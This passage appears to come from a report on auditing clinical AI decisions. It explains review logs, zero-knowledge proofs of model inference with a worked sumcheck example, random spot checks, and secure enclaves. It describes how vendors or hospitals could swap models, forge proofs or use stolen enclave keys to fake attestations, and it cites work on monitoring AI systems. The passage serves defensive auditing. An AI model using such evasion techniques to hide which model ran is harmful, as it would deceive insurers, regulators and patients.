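A signature can show whose account approved a suggestion. DICOM already has a signature for technicians and physicians. It takes the signer's identity from a login or smart card, but it cannot show that the signer looked at anything.

Review times can expose the most careless approvals. The doctor in the earlier example, who approved fifty suggestions in one minute, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to check a record. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the doctor did check, because the doctor may have left the screen open while answering the phone.

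The times also depend on how the software measures them. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) studied people who reviewed AI-generated video advertisements. In one round, the median time on a question about scene quality was zero seconds, because the software had already filled it in from an earlier answer. A different reviewer, who worked without AI findings on screen, took 44 seconds. The timer also missed the time reviewers spent on their first question, because it started only when they answered it. An auditor with only the log could easily mistake these effects of the software for carelessness by the reviewer.

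Recording which parts of the chart the reviewer opened may be more useful than recording how long the review took. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a single AI model as the reviewer. When told that the error rate was 3%, although the true rate was 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true rate, it looked something up in all 40. Overall, the model corrected the error whenever it opened a line that exposed one, and all 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it had not opened such a line. Doctors may behave differently, especially since the model's instructions spelled out the costs of checking and of mistakes. But the result suggests that an insurer should first ask whether the doctor opened the hemoglobin result, and then how long the review took.

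Many hospitals could already answer that question from their log of who opened each chart, though patients generally cannot get this log. Hospitals could include a commitment to it in each entry in the chain, so that no one could change the log in their own favor after a dispute began. But doctors who knew that insurers checked the log might open the result out of habit, without reading it, and then approve the suggestion.

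## Can a proof show which model produced a result?

A log entry can name the model that made a suggestion, but the hospital writes the entry and could name the wrong one. A zero-knowledge proof gives stronger evidence because it shows that the approved model gives this output for the record the hospital committed to. For a simple risk score, a desktop computer can make the proof in under a second. Proofs for large language models are much slower, though the computation they need has fallen sharply since 2024. The main weakness is that most systems prove the output of a rounded copy of the model, which can differ from the output of the model used in the clinic.

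### From a model to a proof

Engineers call running a trained model on new data *inference*. Suppose the vendor runs the anemia model for the hospital on its own server and has to prove a result to the insurer. A proof of inference takes six steps:

1. The vendor commits to the model's parameters when the regulator approves it, and the hospital commits to the patient's data before the model runs.
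2. The vendor rounds the parameters and the data to whole numbers, because the usual proof methods work with whole numbers. The commitments have to cover the rounded values.
3. The vendor writes the model's calculation as equations over a *finite field*. One example is the whole numbers from 0 to 96, where counting past 96 leads back to 0, as on a clock.
4. It proves the sums in these equations with a method called *sumcheck*.
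5. It proves the other steps, such as comparing a score with a threshold, by showing that each result appears in a public table. This is a *lookup*.
6. The insurer checks the proof against the commitments.

Much of the proof relies on sumcheck, because neural networks mostly multiply numbers by weights, which make up most of their parameters, and add up the results. Peng and colleagues point out that sumcheck also suits the structure of networks, in which each layer feeds the next. The prover starts at the output and uses sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it. In the end only claims about the parameters and the input remain, and the verifier checks these against the commitments.

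### Proving a score of 31

A very small model can show how sumcheck works. It multiplies four numbers describing a patient by four secret weights, adds the results to get a score, and sounds an alarm if the score is 30 or more. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For example, −5 is the same as 92.

| Position (*X*, *Y*) | Secret weight | Private input | Product |
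|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | | | 31 |

The vendor turns the weights and the inputs into two formulas and commits to both:

*w*(*X*, *Y*) = 3 − *X* + 2*Y* − 3*XY*

*v*(*X*, *Y*) = 4 − 3*X* − *Y* + 2*XY*

At the four positions in the table, *w* gives the weights and *v* gives the inputs. The formulas also have values at other positions, such as (2, 3), and the auditor uses these to catch false claims. The vendor says that the score is 31, and the check goes like this:

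1. The vendor adds up the products for *Y* = 0 and *Y* = 1 but leaves *X* open, which gives 27 − 30*X* + 7*X*². It sends this formula to the auditor.
2. The auditor tries both values of *X*. The formula gives 27 at 0 and 4 at 1, which add up to 31, as claimed.
3. The auditor picks a random challenge, *X* = 2. The formula gives 27 − 60 + 28 = −5, or 92. The vendor now has to show that the products at *X* = 2 add up to 92.
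4. The vendor sends −2 + 11*Y* − 12*Y*². The values at 0 and 1 are −2 and −3, which add up to −5, or 92.
5. The auditor picks a second challenge, *Y* = 3. The formula gives −2 + 33 − 108 = −77, or 20.
6. The vendor opens its commitments at the position (2, 3). The weight formula gives 86 and the input formula gives 7. Since 86 × 7 = 602, which leaves a remainder of 20, the auditor accepts the score.

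Adding four products directly would be quicker than using sumcheck. But each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products needs only 20 rounds.

Now suppose the vendor wants to hide that the alarm should have sounded, and claims a score of 29. It cannot send the true first message, because that message's values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 4, which do not add up to 29. It could instead send 26 − 30*X* + 7*X*², whose values at 0 and 1 are 26 and 3. At *X* = 2 this gives −6, which is 91 modulo 97, but the true value is 92. The vendor therefore has to send a false second message too, for example −2 + 10*Y* − 12*Y*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −6. At *Y* = 3 this gives −80, which is 17 modulo 97. But the commitments still open to 86 and 7, whose product is 20 modulo 97 rather than 17, so the auditor rejects the claim.

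The vendor could pass the check with a false result by luck. Two different formulas of this kind can agree at up to two values, so a false message has up to a 2 in 97 chance of matching the true one at the auditor's challenge. Over two rounds, the chance that a false result passes is up to about 4%.

A 4% chance that a false message passes is too high, especially since the auditor usually isn't there to pick the challenges. In most real systems, the prover calculates each challenge by applying a hash function to the messages so far, which produces a file that anyone can check later. A dishonest vendor could then try false messages in private until one passed, which would take about 25 attempts. Real systems avoid this by drawing challenges from a very large field, often with about 2^254 elements.

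A large field also prevents scores from wrapping round. Modulo 97, a score of 128 would look the same as 31.

### Why sumcheck alone hides nothing

The auditor in this example has not seen the weights or the inputs, but has learned something about both. The first message shows that the first two products add up to 27 and the other two to 4. Opening the weight formula at (2, 3) also gives the auditor an equation for the four weights:

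2*w*₁ − 3*w*₂ − 4*w*₃ + 6*w*₄ = 86 (modulo 97)

Four proofs with different challenges would usually give four different equations, which is enough to work out all the weights. The same vendor would therefore reveal its weights after serving four patients.

The remedy is *masking*, which means adding random numbers that cancel out where they would affect the result. For example, the vendor can add a random multiple of *X*(1 − *X*) to the weight formula before committing to it. This term is zero when *X* is 0 or 1, so the four weights and the score stay the same. At *X* = 2, it is −2 times the random multiplier, so the auditor sees an unpredictable number instead of 86. The vendor can similarly hide its messages by committing to a second, random formula and running sumcheck on a combination of the two.

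The vendor needs enough random terms to cover every value it reveals. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are needed in advance from the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). They assume the architecture is public, so a vendor that considers its architecture a trade secret would need a different method. A vendor that uses one commitment for thousands of patients needs a further precaution, such as proving the last multiplication without revealing either of the numbers being multiplied.

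### Looking up the alarm

Sumcheck can prove that the score is 31, but not that it meets the alarm threshold of 30, because that comparison is not a sum. The vendor can prove the comparison by subtracting 30 from the score and showing that the result is in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 48. A score of 31 gives 1, which is in the table, while a score of 29 gives −1, which equals 96 modulo 97 and is not in the table. This works as long as scores stay between 0 and 78. The vendor could also keep the score hidden and prove only that the alarm was correct.

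Neural networks contain many curved functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the table lists pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is on the list. A common method is to check this equation at a random challenge *r*:

Σ 1/(*r* − *aᵢ*) = Σ *mⱼ*/(*r* − *tⱼ*)

Here the *aᵢ* are the values the prover looked up, the *tⱼ* are the rows of the table, and *mⱼ* is the number of times the prover used row *j*. If a looked-up value is missing from the table, no term on the right matches its term on the left, so in a large field the two sides almost never agree. Both sides are sums, so the prover can use sumcheck again, without revealing which rows it used.

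### What does a proof cost?

Checking a proof usually takes a few seconds or less. Making one takes a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

Sanjaya and colleagues compared the time needed to run a model with the time needed to prove its result. They used the proof system from *zkGPT*, which Qu, Sun and colleagues presented at a 2025 security conference, and tested it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model took 94.55 milliseconds to produce a response for 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. It needed 240.5 gigabytes of memory for 64 tokens and 532.4 gigabytes for 256.

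Using more than 16 cores barely sped up the proofs. zkComposer, the researchers' system, therefore divides the model into parts and proves them at the same time. Neighboring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the vendor cannot change those values. Dividing the model this way made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times as fast.

Other systems have reached much larger models:

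| System | Date | Model | Machine | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | A language model with 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics processor | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT | 2025, measured again in 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | A server with 192 cores | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens |
| DeepProve | June 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | A server without a graphics processor | 174 tokens a minute |
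| DeepProve | June 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | A server without a graphics processor | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 53 tokens a second |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 110 tokens a second |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report the zkLLM developers' own figures in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey for which they also ran several of these systems. The DeepProve figures come from *DeepProve*, by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026). They prove a whole generated answer instead of a single step, and reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

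FlashProve is the newest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to check that a response came from the model the developer claims, and not from one that a routing service swapped in to save money. The speed in the table comes from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Proving still has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion, so the result is less extreme than it looks.

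The rows of the table are not directly comparable because the machines, models, precision and level of security differ. Independent tests have had mixed results. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a server similar to the developers' and got 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 the developers reported for that setup. A model with 7 billion parameters failed in every configuration they tried. With zkLLM, they timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and estimated from that that the whole model would take 25.5 minutes. This is almost twice the time zkLLM's developers reported for a model nearly twice the size, though the hardware and software version were different.

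They found a more serious problem in the zkLLM code they worked with. The code did not tie the weights to the statement it proved, so someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass. The fault is in that version of the software, not in the mathematics, but it would defeat the purpose of the proof for an insurer who wants to know which model ran. An auditor therefore needs reason to trust the program that checks the proof, and a simple first test is to see whether it rejects a proof made with altered weights.

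Many clinical models are far smaller than these. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies facts by weights and converts the total into a probability. Epic's original sepsis model is also a logistic regression. The one in the paper had 108 inputs and used data on people's incomes. On an Apple desktop computer, the proof took 0.6 seconds to make and 0.16 seconds to check. Running the model without a proof took 4.7 millionths of a second, so making the proof was over 100,000 times slower, but few hospitals would notice a delay of 0.6 seconds.

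Medical images are a harder case. The same researchers proved the result of an image model with 3.5 million parameters in 7.8 seconds. A model with 0.4 million parameters took just as long because the software padded both calculations to the same size. The researchers also ran each model only once, so the test provides little evidence of how long proofs would take for the larger models that read scans.

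### A cheaper check based on statistics

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, save time by checking only a small part of the calculation:

1. The server commits to every intermediate value in the network.
2. The auditor picks one output value at random. The server reveals it, together with the values and weights that fed into it, and the auditor recalculates it.
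3. The auditor picks one of those earlier values at random and checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

The auditor has to follow a whole path because two different models can look alike in their early layers, and a check of isolated values could easily miss the places where they differ.

This takes the server milliseconds instead of minutes. The commitments still rely on cryptography, but the rest of the argument is statistical. It assumes that two models with clearly different behavior will also differ at many points inside, so a random path is likely to expose a swap. In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check never missed a swap between models that behaved very differently. The researchers also tried several ways of forging the intermediate values, and all failed. A determined vendor might still find a better forgery, whereas a full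 proof rules out any forgery that a computer could find in a realistic time.

The method could expose a vendor that replaced an expensive model with a much cheaper one. It is less likely to catch a slightly updated version that no regulator has seen, because the two versions may be almost the same internally. It also reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values, so it is not zero-knowledge as it stands. A court's expert could use it under a protective order, but a vendor would probably not want to run it for every insurer.

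### Proving a random few

A hospital can also save money by making full proofs for only a few decisions. Xia and colleagues describe the general idea as committing first and proving later. For clinical decisions it could work like this:

1. The hospital commits to every decision in a hash chain that has an outside witness.
2. The auditor then picks some of the logged decisions at random.
3. The vendor makes a proof for each of them.
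4. The auditor treats a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise the vendor could blame every awkward case on a lost file.

Suppose an unapproved model produced the output in 1% of cases, and an auditor checks 300 cases chosen at random. The chance that none of the 300 came from the unapproved model is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. This holds whether the hospital made 10,000 decisions or a million.

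Proving only a sample of decisions saves a lot of time. At the speed Sanjaya and colleagues measured for zkGPT, proving 100,000 decisions one after another would take about 171 days, while proving 300 would take about 12 hours. For the small logistic regression, Scaramuzza and colleagues found that proving 1% of decisions reduced the average time to 5.7 milliseconds per decision.

Random checks are much less likely to catch rare problems. If the unapproved model handled only 0.1% of cases, 300 checks would have only about a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. A single swapped decision would almost certainly go undetected. But because the hospital has committed to every decision, a patient who doubts hers can ask for a proof of it. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider this the best use of full zero-knowledge proofs, since the auditor can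 check a single decision months later from a stored file.

The 95% figure also assumes that the unapproved model gave a different output each time. A proof shows what the approved model gives for an input, not which program the server ran. If a cheaper model suggested anemia for our patient and the approved model would have done the same, the vendor can still prove the suggestion. Suppose the cheaper model handled every case but disagreed with the approved one in only 1% of them. The auditor would then need 300 checks to have a 95% chance of catching the vendor. Logging the exact score helps, because two models that both output "anemia" will rarely give the same score to several decimal places.

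The vendor must not be able to predict which cases the auditor will pick, or it could run the approved model only for those. The vendor also has to keep every old version of the model for as long as someone might ask for a proof. Many language models generate text partly at random, and for these the vendor also has to save the seed, the number that starts the random process.

### Is the proved model the one in the clinic?

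The proof that the score was 31 used the weights 3, 5, 2 and 1. Suppose these are rounded versions of the clinic's weights, which are 2.8, 4.8, 1.9 and 0.9. For the same patient, the clinic's model gives 29.3, and no alarm sounds. The vendor can still use the rounded weights to make a valid proof that the score was 31 and that the alarm should have sounded, even though neither is true of the model the doctor relied on.

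Finer rounding makes such conflicts rarer. If the vendor multiplies everything by 10 before rounding, the weights become 28, 48, 19 and 9, the score is 293 and the alarm sounds at 300. The rounded model then gives the same result as the clinic's. However, the larger numbers require more computation and no longer fit in the field of 97, where 293 would become 2.

Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error of modern tools at up to 0.1%. For a threshold of 30, that is 0.03 points, so it would matter only for patients very close to the threshold. They recommend checking whether the error is small enough for the regulator's purposes and, if it isn't, rounding less or proving a limit on the error. The effect is harder to limit in a language model, because a tiny difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it.

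A rounded model can be as accurate as the original and still disagree with it about individual patients, if the two make mistakes on different people. An insurer checking one woman's diagnosis needs to know whether the two models agree about her. Developers often reply that rounding barely affects accuracy, and Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss for DeepProve, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether the models agree about a particular patient.

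The simplest solution is to use the rounded model in the clinic too, so that there is only one model. The regulator would then have to approve the rounded version, and the hospital would have to test its performance on real patients. Different chips would also have to give identical results, but ordinary AI hardware can add decimals in different orders and round them slightly differently. Xia and colleagues list exact agreement between machines as an open problem.

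The proved model can differ from the one people expect for reasons other than rounding. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn of a "deployment integrity" gap, in which a company commits to the audited model but runs another for its customers. A log of every output, tied to the commitment, narrows the gap, as does secure hardware that reports which program it is running.

The approved fingerprint can also be out of date or fail to cover a hospital's own version of the model. When hospitals retrain a model on their own patients, as they can with Epic's newer sepsis model, each version needs its own fingerprint. Someone would have to record which fingerprint belongs to each hospital's model and since when. For a billing tool that no regulator reviews, the hospital and the insurer would have to agree on a fingerprint themselves.

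Software usually converts a record into numbers before running the model, for example by changing units or filling in a missing blood test. The proof has to cover this conversion too. If it covers only the model, an error or deliberate manipulation in the conversion will go unnoticed. The hospital should therefore commit to the original laboratory result, and the vendor should prove both the conversion and the model's computation.

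A fingerprint also does not show that the model is any good. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. The architecture and number of parameters look right, and the proof is valid, but most of the calculation does nothing useful. This would matter if a hospital paid for a large model that nobody had tested, but less if a regulator had tested the committed model, because the test results would then apply to the same weights. Vendors can also use proofs to support claims about accuracy or fairness, but they would have to prove a different statement.

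### Has anyone tried this in medicine?

Much of the medical work consists of designs, such as the hospital example from Xing and colleagues described at the start. The systems in the table of costs produced proofs for general-purpose language models. Scaramuzza and colleagues used income and credit data and a standard image dataset, and they caution that their framework may not transfer directly to health care.

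Jiang, Lyu and colleagues come closer in *Privacy-Preserving UCB Decision Process Verification via zk-SNARKs* with an "AI doctor", which they presented at the IJCAI conference in 2024. The AI doctor is a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain results, such as doses of an antidepressant. It balances the option that has worked best so far against options it knows less about. It commits to the patient's data and its own parameters, gives its advice, and sends the insurer a proof that the advice followed from that data and those parameters.

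The researchers ran a simulation with three options, whose average rewards were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and up to 200 choices. They did not build or test this with an insurer or a patient. The proofs were tens of kilobytes and took milliseconds to check. The adapted algorithm, which used rounded numbers, earned more than the original at some settings and less at others. The researchers present the gains as an advantage, but rounding changed the algorithm's behavior, so some patients in a real trial of antidepressants might have received a different dose.

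The design also has a security problem. It uses Groth16, a type of proof that needs a setup step before anyone can make proofs. The setup produces a secret, and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs that pass every check. In the researchers' workflow, the AI doctor runs the setup itself, so a dishonest one could forge a proof for any result. The insurer would need someone else to run the setup, ideally in a public procedure with many participants.

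Proof systems based only on hash functions need no secret setup. Scaramuzza and colleagues add that these systems should withstand future quantum computers, while Groth16 and the system they used would not. Quantum resistance could matter for a malpractice case decades from now. But hash-based proofs are larger and slower to check.

### Can a hospital buy such proofs?

A few companies sell or develop the technology, but no vendor of clinical AI appears to offer proofs with its product yet. Lagrange markets its DeepProve system as a way to prove that a particular model produced an output from a particular input, while protecting the model's weights. Anthropic has released the code for FlashProve, but only as a prototype.

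Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by a technology company, compared this announcement with Attestable's own technical description. In that description, Attestable calls its speeds "alpha results", limits inputs and outputs together to about 16,000 tokens, and says its system rounds matrix multiplications, which make up most of the calculation, to 8-bit whole numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the rounding gap could be considerable. As of August 12, Attestable had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat its tests, so an insurer would have to take the company's word for its results.

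Even a finished product may be unsuitable for an audit. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI systems in use and found commercial technology supporting 15 of them. But he concluded that their readiness for use depends on the company's cooperation, and an auditor often has to allow for a company that won't cooperate.

Hospitals that want to start now could begin with their small risk scores. The software Scaramuzza and colleagues used for these is publicly available. The vendor would mainly have to publish a commitment to the weights and agree to answer requests for proofs.

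## Can secure hardware vouch for the decision more cheaply?

A processor can run the clinic's model in a sealed-off area and sign a statement of what it ran. In most recent tests, this slowed large models by between 1% and 40%, depending mainly on the setup, which is far less than a proof would slow them. It also works on the model the doctor relies on rather than a rounded copy. But the insurer has to trust the company that made the chip, the program in the sealed area and whoever keeps the machine. Trusting the machine's keeper became harder in 2025, when researchers extracted secret keys from such hardware.

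### How an enclave works

The sealed-off area is a *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the machine's main operating system never receives, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. The hardware is also designed to detect changes to the memory.

*Attestation* lets outsiders check which program the enclave has loaded. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of that program, called a *measurement*, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

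Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its TDX protects a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. TDX is easier to use because existing software runs on it with few changes, but an auditor also has to trust everything in that operating system.

### One diagnosis, step by step

Suppose the hospital in the anemia case rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company.

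1. The vendor encrypts the model's parameters and sends the file to the machine. The hospital does the same with the relevant part of the patient's record. Each keeps its own key, so nobody else can read either file yet.
2. The machine starts the enclave and loads the program that will run the model. The chip measures this program and signs the measurement. It includes a fresh random number from each party, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
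3. The vendor and the hospital check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the program they agreed on. If everything matches, each sends its key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The program decrypts the parameters and the record, runs the model and suggests anemia.
5. The enclave signs a statement containing fingerprints of the parameters, the record and the output. The statement leaves with the suggestion.
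6. When the bill arrives, the insurer checks the signature. It compares the fingerprint of the parameters with the one the regulator approved, and the fingerprint of the record with the commitment in the hospital's log.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar sequence for commercial language models. The owner releases the model's key only after attestation, and the enclave must load the model before it accepts private data.

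The chip's measurement covers the program it loads at the start, but not parameters that arrive later, so the program has to fingerprint those itself. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave does this once, when it starts. The enclave also creates its own signing key, which the hardware attests to once, and uses that key to sign each later statement. This is faster than getting a new hardware attestation after every result.

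The insurer has not seen the record, so it cannot recompute the record's fingerprint. The program should therefore use the same random number as the hospital's commitment. The insurer then only has to check that two strings match.

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the signed statement shows which model actually ran, as long as the enclave is secure. But it doesn't show whether the record the hospital encrypted was genuine. The hospital could also run the model several times on slightly different versions of the record and keep the answer that pays best. If the enclave numbered its statements, an auditor could spot the discarded runs as gaps in the hospital's log.

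### How much does it slow the model down?

Three recent papers compared language models running with and without this protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), which had some support from Intel, tested Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 graphics chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the H100 on Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 for Confidential.ai.

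| Hardware | Tested by | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor with SGX | Chrapek and colleagues | 5–6% |
| Intel processor with TDX | Chrapek and colleagues | 6–11% |
| H100 | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% less output |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | 15–17.5% less output, and responses took 21–27% longer |
| B200, well configured | Asad and Grunseid | 1–3% less output |
| B200, with standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% |

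Wang and colleagues report that output speed fell by 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the drop by the slower speed. Their smaller model slowed from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, a drop of 15% from its original speed.

Asad and Grunseid's results help explain why the numbers vary so much. On the B200, the protection barely slows the calculation. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips, including every command the processor sends to the graphics chip. Each command takes about 12 millionths of a second longer than usual. They built a simplified language model that needed about 181 commands for each step. The protected version took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one when the processor sent the commands one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them together.

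Protecting a large model can also add substantial overhead if the model does not fit on one processor. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two Intel processors, the overhead rose to 12–24% with TDX and as much as 230% with SGX. The processors had to encrypt the data passing between them, and the software placed data in memory inefficiently.

The H100's low overhead in the first study also reflects weaker protection. Chrapek and colleagues point out that this chip does not encrypt its memory or its direct links to other graphics chips. The B200 encrypts those links.

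None of these tests used a clinical model, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long an enclave takes to start and attest itself. A hospital that kept one enclave running all day would face that delay only once. Even a 40% slowdown is small compared with the overhead of a proof, which is still 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, the newest system in the previous section.

### What have hospitals used enclaves for?

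The best-documented medical use is testing a vendor's model on a hospital's records. In *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing*, the University of California, San Francisco describes how it started a project to do this in 2020 with Intel, Microsoft and the security company Fortanix. The project became the start-up BeeKeeperAI.

Microsoft outlines a procedure in which the hospital selects and encrypts records that fit the vendor's specification, and the vendor sends an encrypted model. An enclave in the hospital's cloud environment then runs the model on the records. The vendor receives a report that both sides have approved.

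In June 2021, BeeKeeperAI sent models to two data holders in this way. According to Microsoft Azure's *Accelerating healthcare AI innovation with zero trust technology*, the data holders could not see the models, the models' owner could not see the data, and BeeKeeperAI could see neither. The article gives no accuracy results, so it is evidence that the process worked but not that any of the models were accurate.

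In May 2025, BeeKeeperAI announced that two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, would use its platform to test models for chronic heart failure. This was the first testing service certified by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and AI developers. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that when the service launched, no model was being tested and none was in the pipeline. Vendors can decide whether to publish their results, so they can withhold poor ones. The service does not test how a model performs at the hospital that wants to buy it.

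CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* says the platform keeps a permanent record of the model and data versions used in each run, which could later help an auditor check whether a hospital was using the version the vendor had tested. The rules also forbid data holders from withholding unfavorable data. However, the data holder itself attests that its data meet the specification, and the enclave cannot check this. Icahn also invests in BeeKeeperAI, as both the company and CHAI disclose. Neither CHAI nor the company reports how accurate any model was.

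Google Cloud and MLCommons, an organization that develops AI benchmarks, have added enclaves to MedPerf, a platform for testing medical models across institutions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the enclaves hide both the model's code and the patients' data.

There is less evidence about enclaves in everyday care. Super Protocol's *Confidential AI for healthcare* describes a customer, Yma Health, that uses protected Nvidia chips in a private cloud to run software for anonymizing patient data. Super Protocol says this makes medical AI "dramatically" more efficient, but it sells the service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows developers how to run an encrypted medical model in an enclave, but its example uses a publicly available model and is not a hospital's working system.

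### Whom does the insurer have to trust?

Xia and colleagues point out that enclaves require trust in the hardware vendor and in the way the enclave is built. Zero-knowledge proofs rest on mathematical assumptions instead, although the software that checks them can also have faults.

The chip maker vouches for every attestation. If the chip's design has a flaw, an attacker may be able to read the enclave's contents or forge its attestations. *Secure phasing of private genomes in a trusted execution environment with TX-Phase*, which uses SGX to analyze people's DNA, notes that researchers have found various vulnerabilities in SGX and that Intel's latest products fix most of them. Attestation also reports the hardware's security status, so a hospital can refuse to send a record to a machine with a known, unpatched flaw, but it gives no warning of flaws that nobody has reported.

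A matching measurement shows that the enclave is running the agreed program, but not that the program does what it should. The program could fingerprint the approved parameters and then run different ones, or write the patient's hemoglobin result to a file outside the enclave. Someone independent therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the build has the same measurement.

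Vendors can allow this and keep their parameters secret, because the program that loads and runs a model can be published without them. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish the software that runs models in its Model Vault service so that outside auditors can check that it does not log or leak customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The service is not specific to health care, but a vendor of clinical AI could do the same. The published program should also include the code that converts the record into numbers.

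### What if the audited party owns the machine?

In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Their work also undermined attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics chips, which rely on an enclave in the main processor. The attacks required physical access to the machines, and Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist such physical attacks.

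That answer is reasonable for a company that rents a machine in a guarded data center and worries about hackers or a curious administrator. It is less reassuring in an audit, where the party under suspicion may have the machine in its own building. With a stolen attestation key, that party could run a different model on an ordinary computer, sign a statement that an enclave had run the approved model, and pass all of the insurer's checks.

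The risk depends on who has physical control of the machine. A hospital that broke into its own enclave could copy the vendor's parameters and send the insurer false statements. If the vendor had the machine, it could break in to read patients' records and hide a change of model. A cloud company usually has less to gain from either, but the hospital, the vendor and the insurer all have to trust its staff and physical security. BeeKeeperAI's customers can use Microsoft's cloud or install the system on their own premises. Installing it on a hospital's premises gives the hospital more control over its records, but gives the vendor less assurance that its model is safe.

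Ansari treats a company that subverts attestation as an adversary that monitoring must withstand, and finds no method adequate against an adversary with the resources of a state. The 2025 work suggests that attacking an enclave may take far fewer resources.

An insurer can reduce the risk by requiring a cloud company with no stake in the result to keep the machine. An attestation does not normally show where the machine is, so the cloud company would also have to confirm that the chip is one of its own.

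The hospital should also have an outside service timestamp each signed statement on the day the enclave makes it. Otherwise, someone who extracted a chip's key in 2030 could forge a statement about a diagnosis from 2026. With this practice in place, the forgery would be detectable because it would lack a timestamp from 2026.

### Can a proof make up for a broken enclave?

Some designs use an enclave to keep data secret and a zero-knowledge proof to show that the calculation was correct. *zkFL-Health* (Sharma, Petrovic and Kaushik, 2025) proposes such a system for hospitals that train a model together. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, commits to the resulting parameter changes and sends them to a central server, where an enclave combines them. The server must then prove that it used exactly the changes the hospitals committed to, so that its operator cannot leave out or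 alter a hospital's contribution. A shared ledger records the proof.

The paper reports results from a simulation of five hospitals, although its abstract describes only a plan for evaluating the system. A chest X-ray model with about 8 million parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.865 for ordinary joint training. The proof took 45.2 seconds on a graphics chip and about 10 minutes on an ordinary processor.

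These figures are presented as measurements, but they do not cover the whole design. Sharma and colleagues assumed the server had an enclave and give no separate figure for the enclave's cost. Their conclusion that the ledger could serve 50 hospitals is a projection.

The 45.2-second proof also covers less than the abstract suggests. It checks the steps for combining the hospitals' changes, but not the full calculation over all 8 million parameters, which the design relies on the enclave to do correctly. If someone broke the enclave and altered those sums, the proof might still pass. The paper still calls the system "trustless" and describes certain attacks on enclaves as a "theoretical risk".

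Even a complete proof of this kind would cover only how the hospitals trained the model. It could help a regulator trace where the approved parameters came from, but it would not show which model produced the diagnosis in an insurer's dispute.

For clinical decisions, a hospital could instead run every case in an enclave and have the vendor make full proofs for a random few. The enclave would keep routine computation low, and the proofs would not require trust in the chip maker or whoever kept the machine. A vendor that forged attestations to hide a different model could not prove any sampled result that the approved model would not have given. This would work only if the enclave ran the same rounded model as the proof.

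## Can a model be tested at many hospitals without moving the records?

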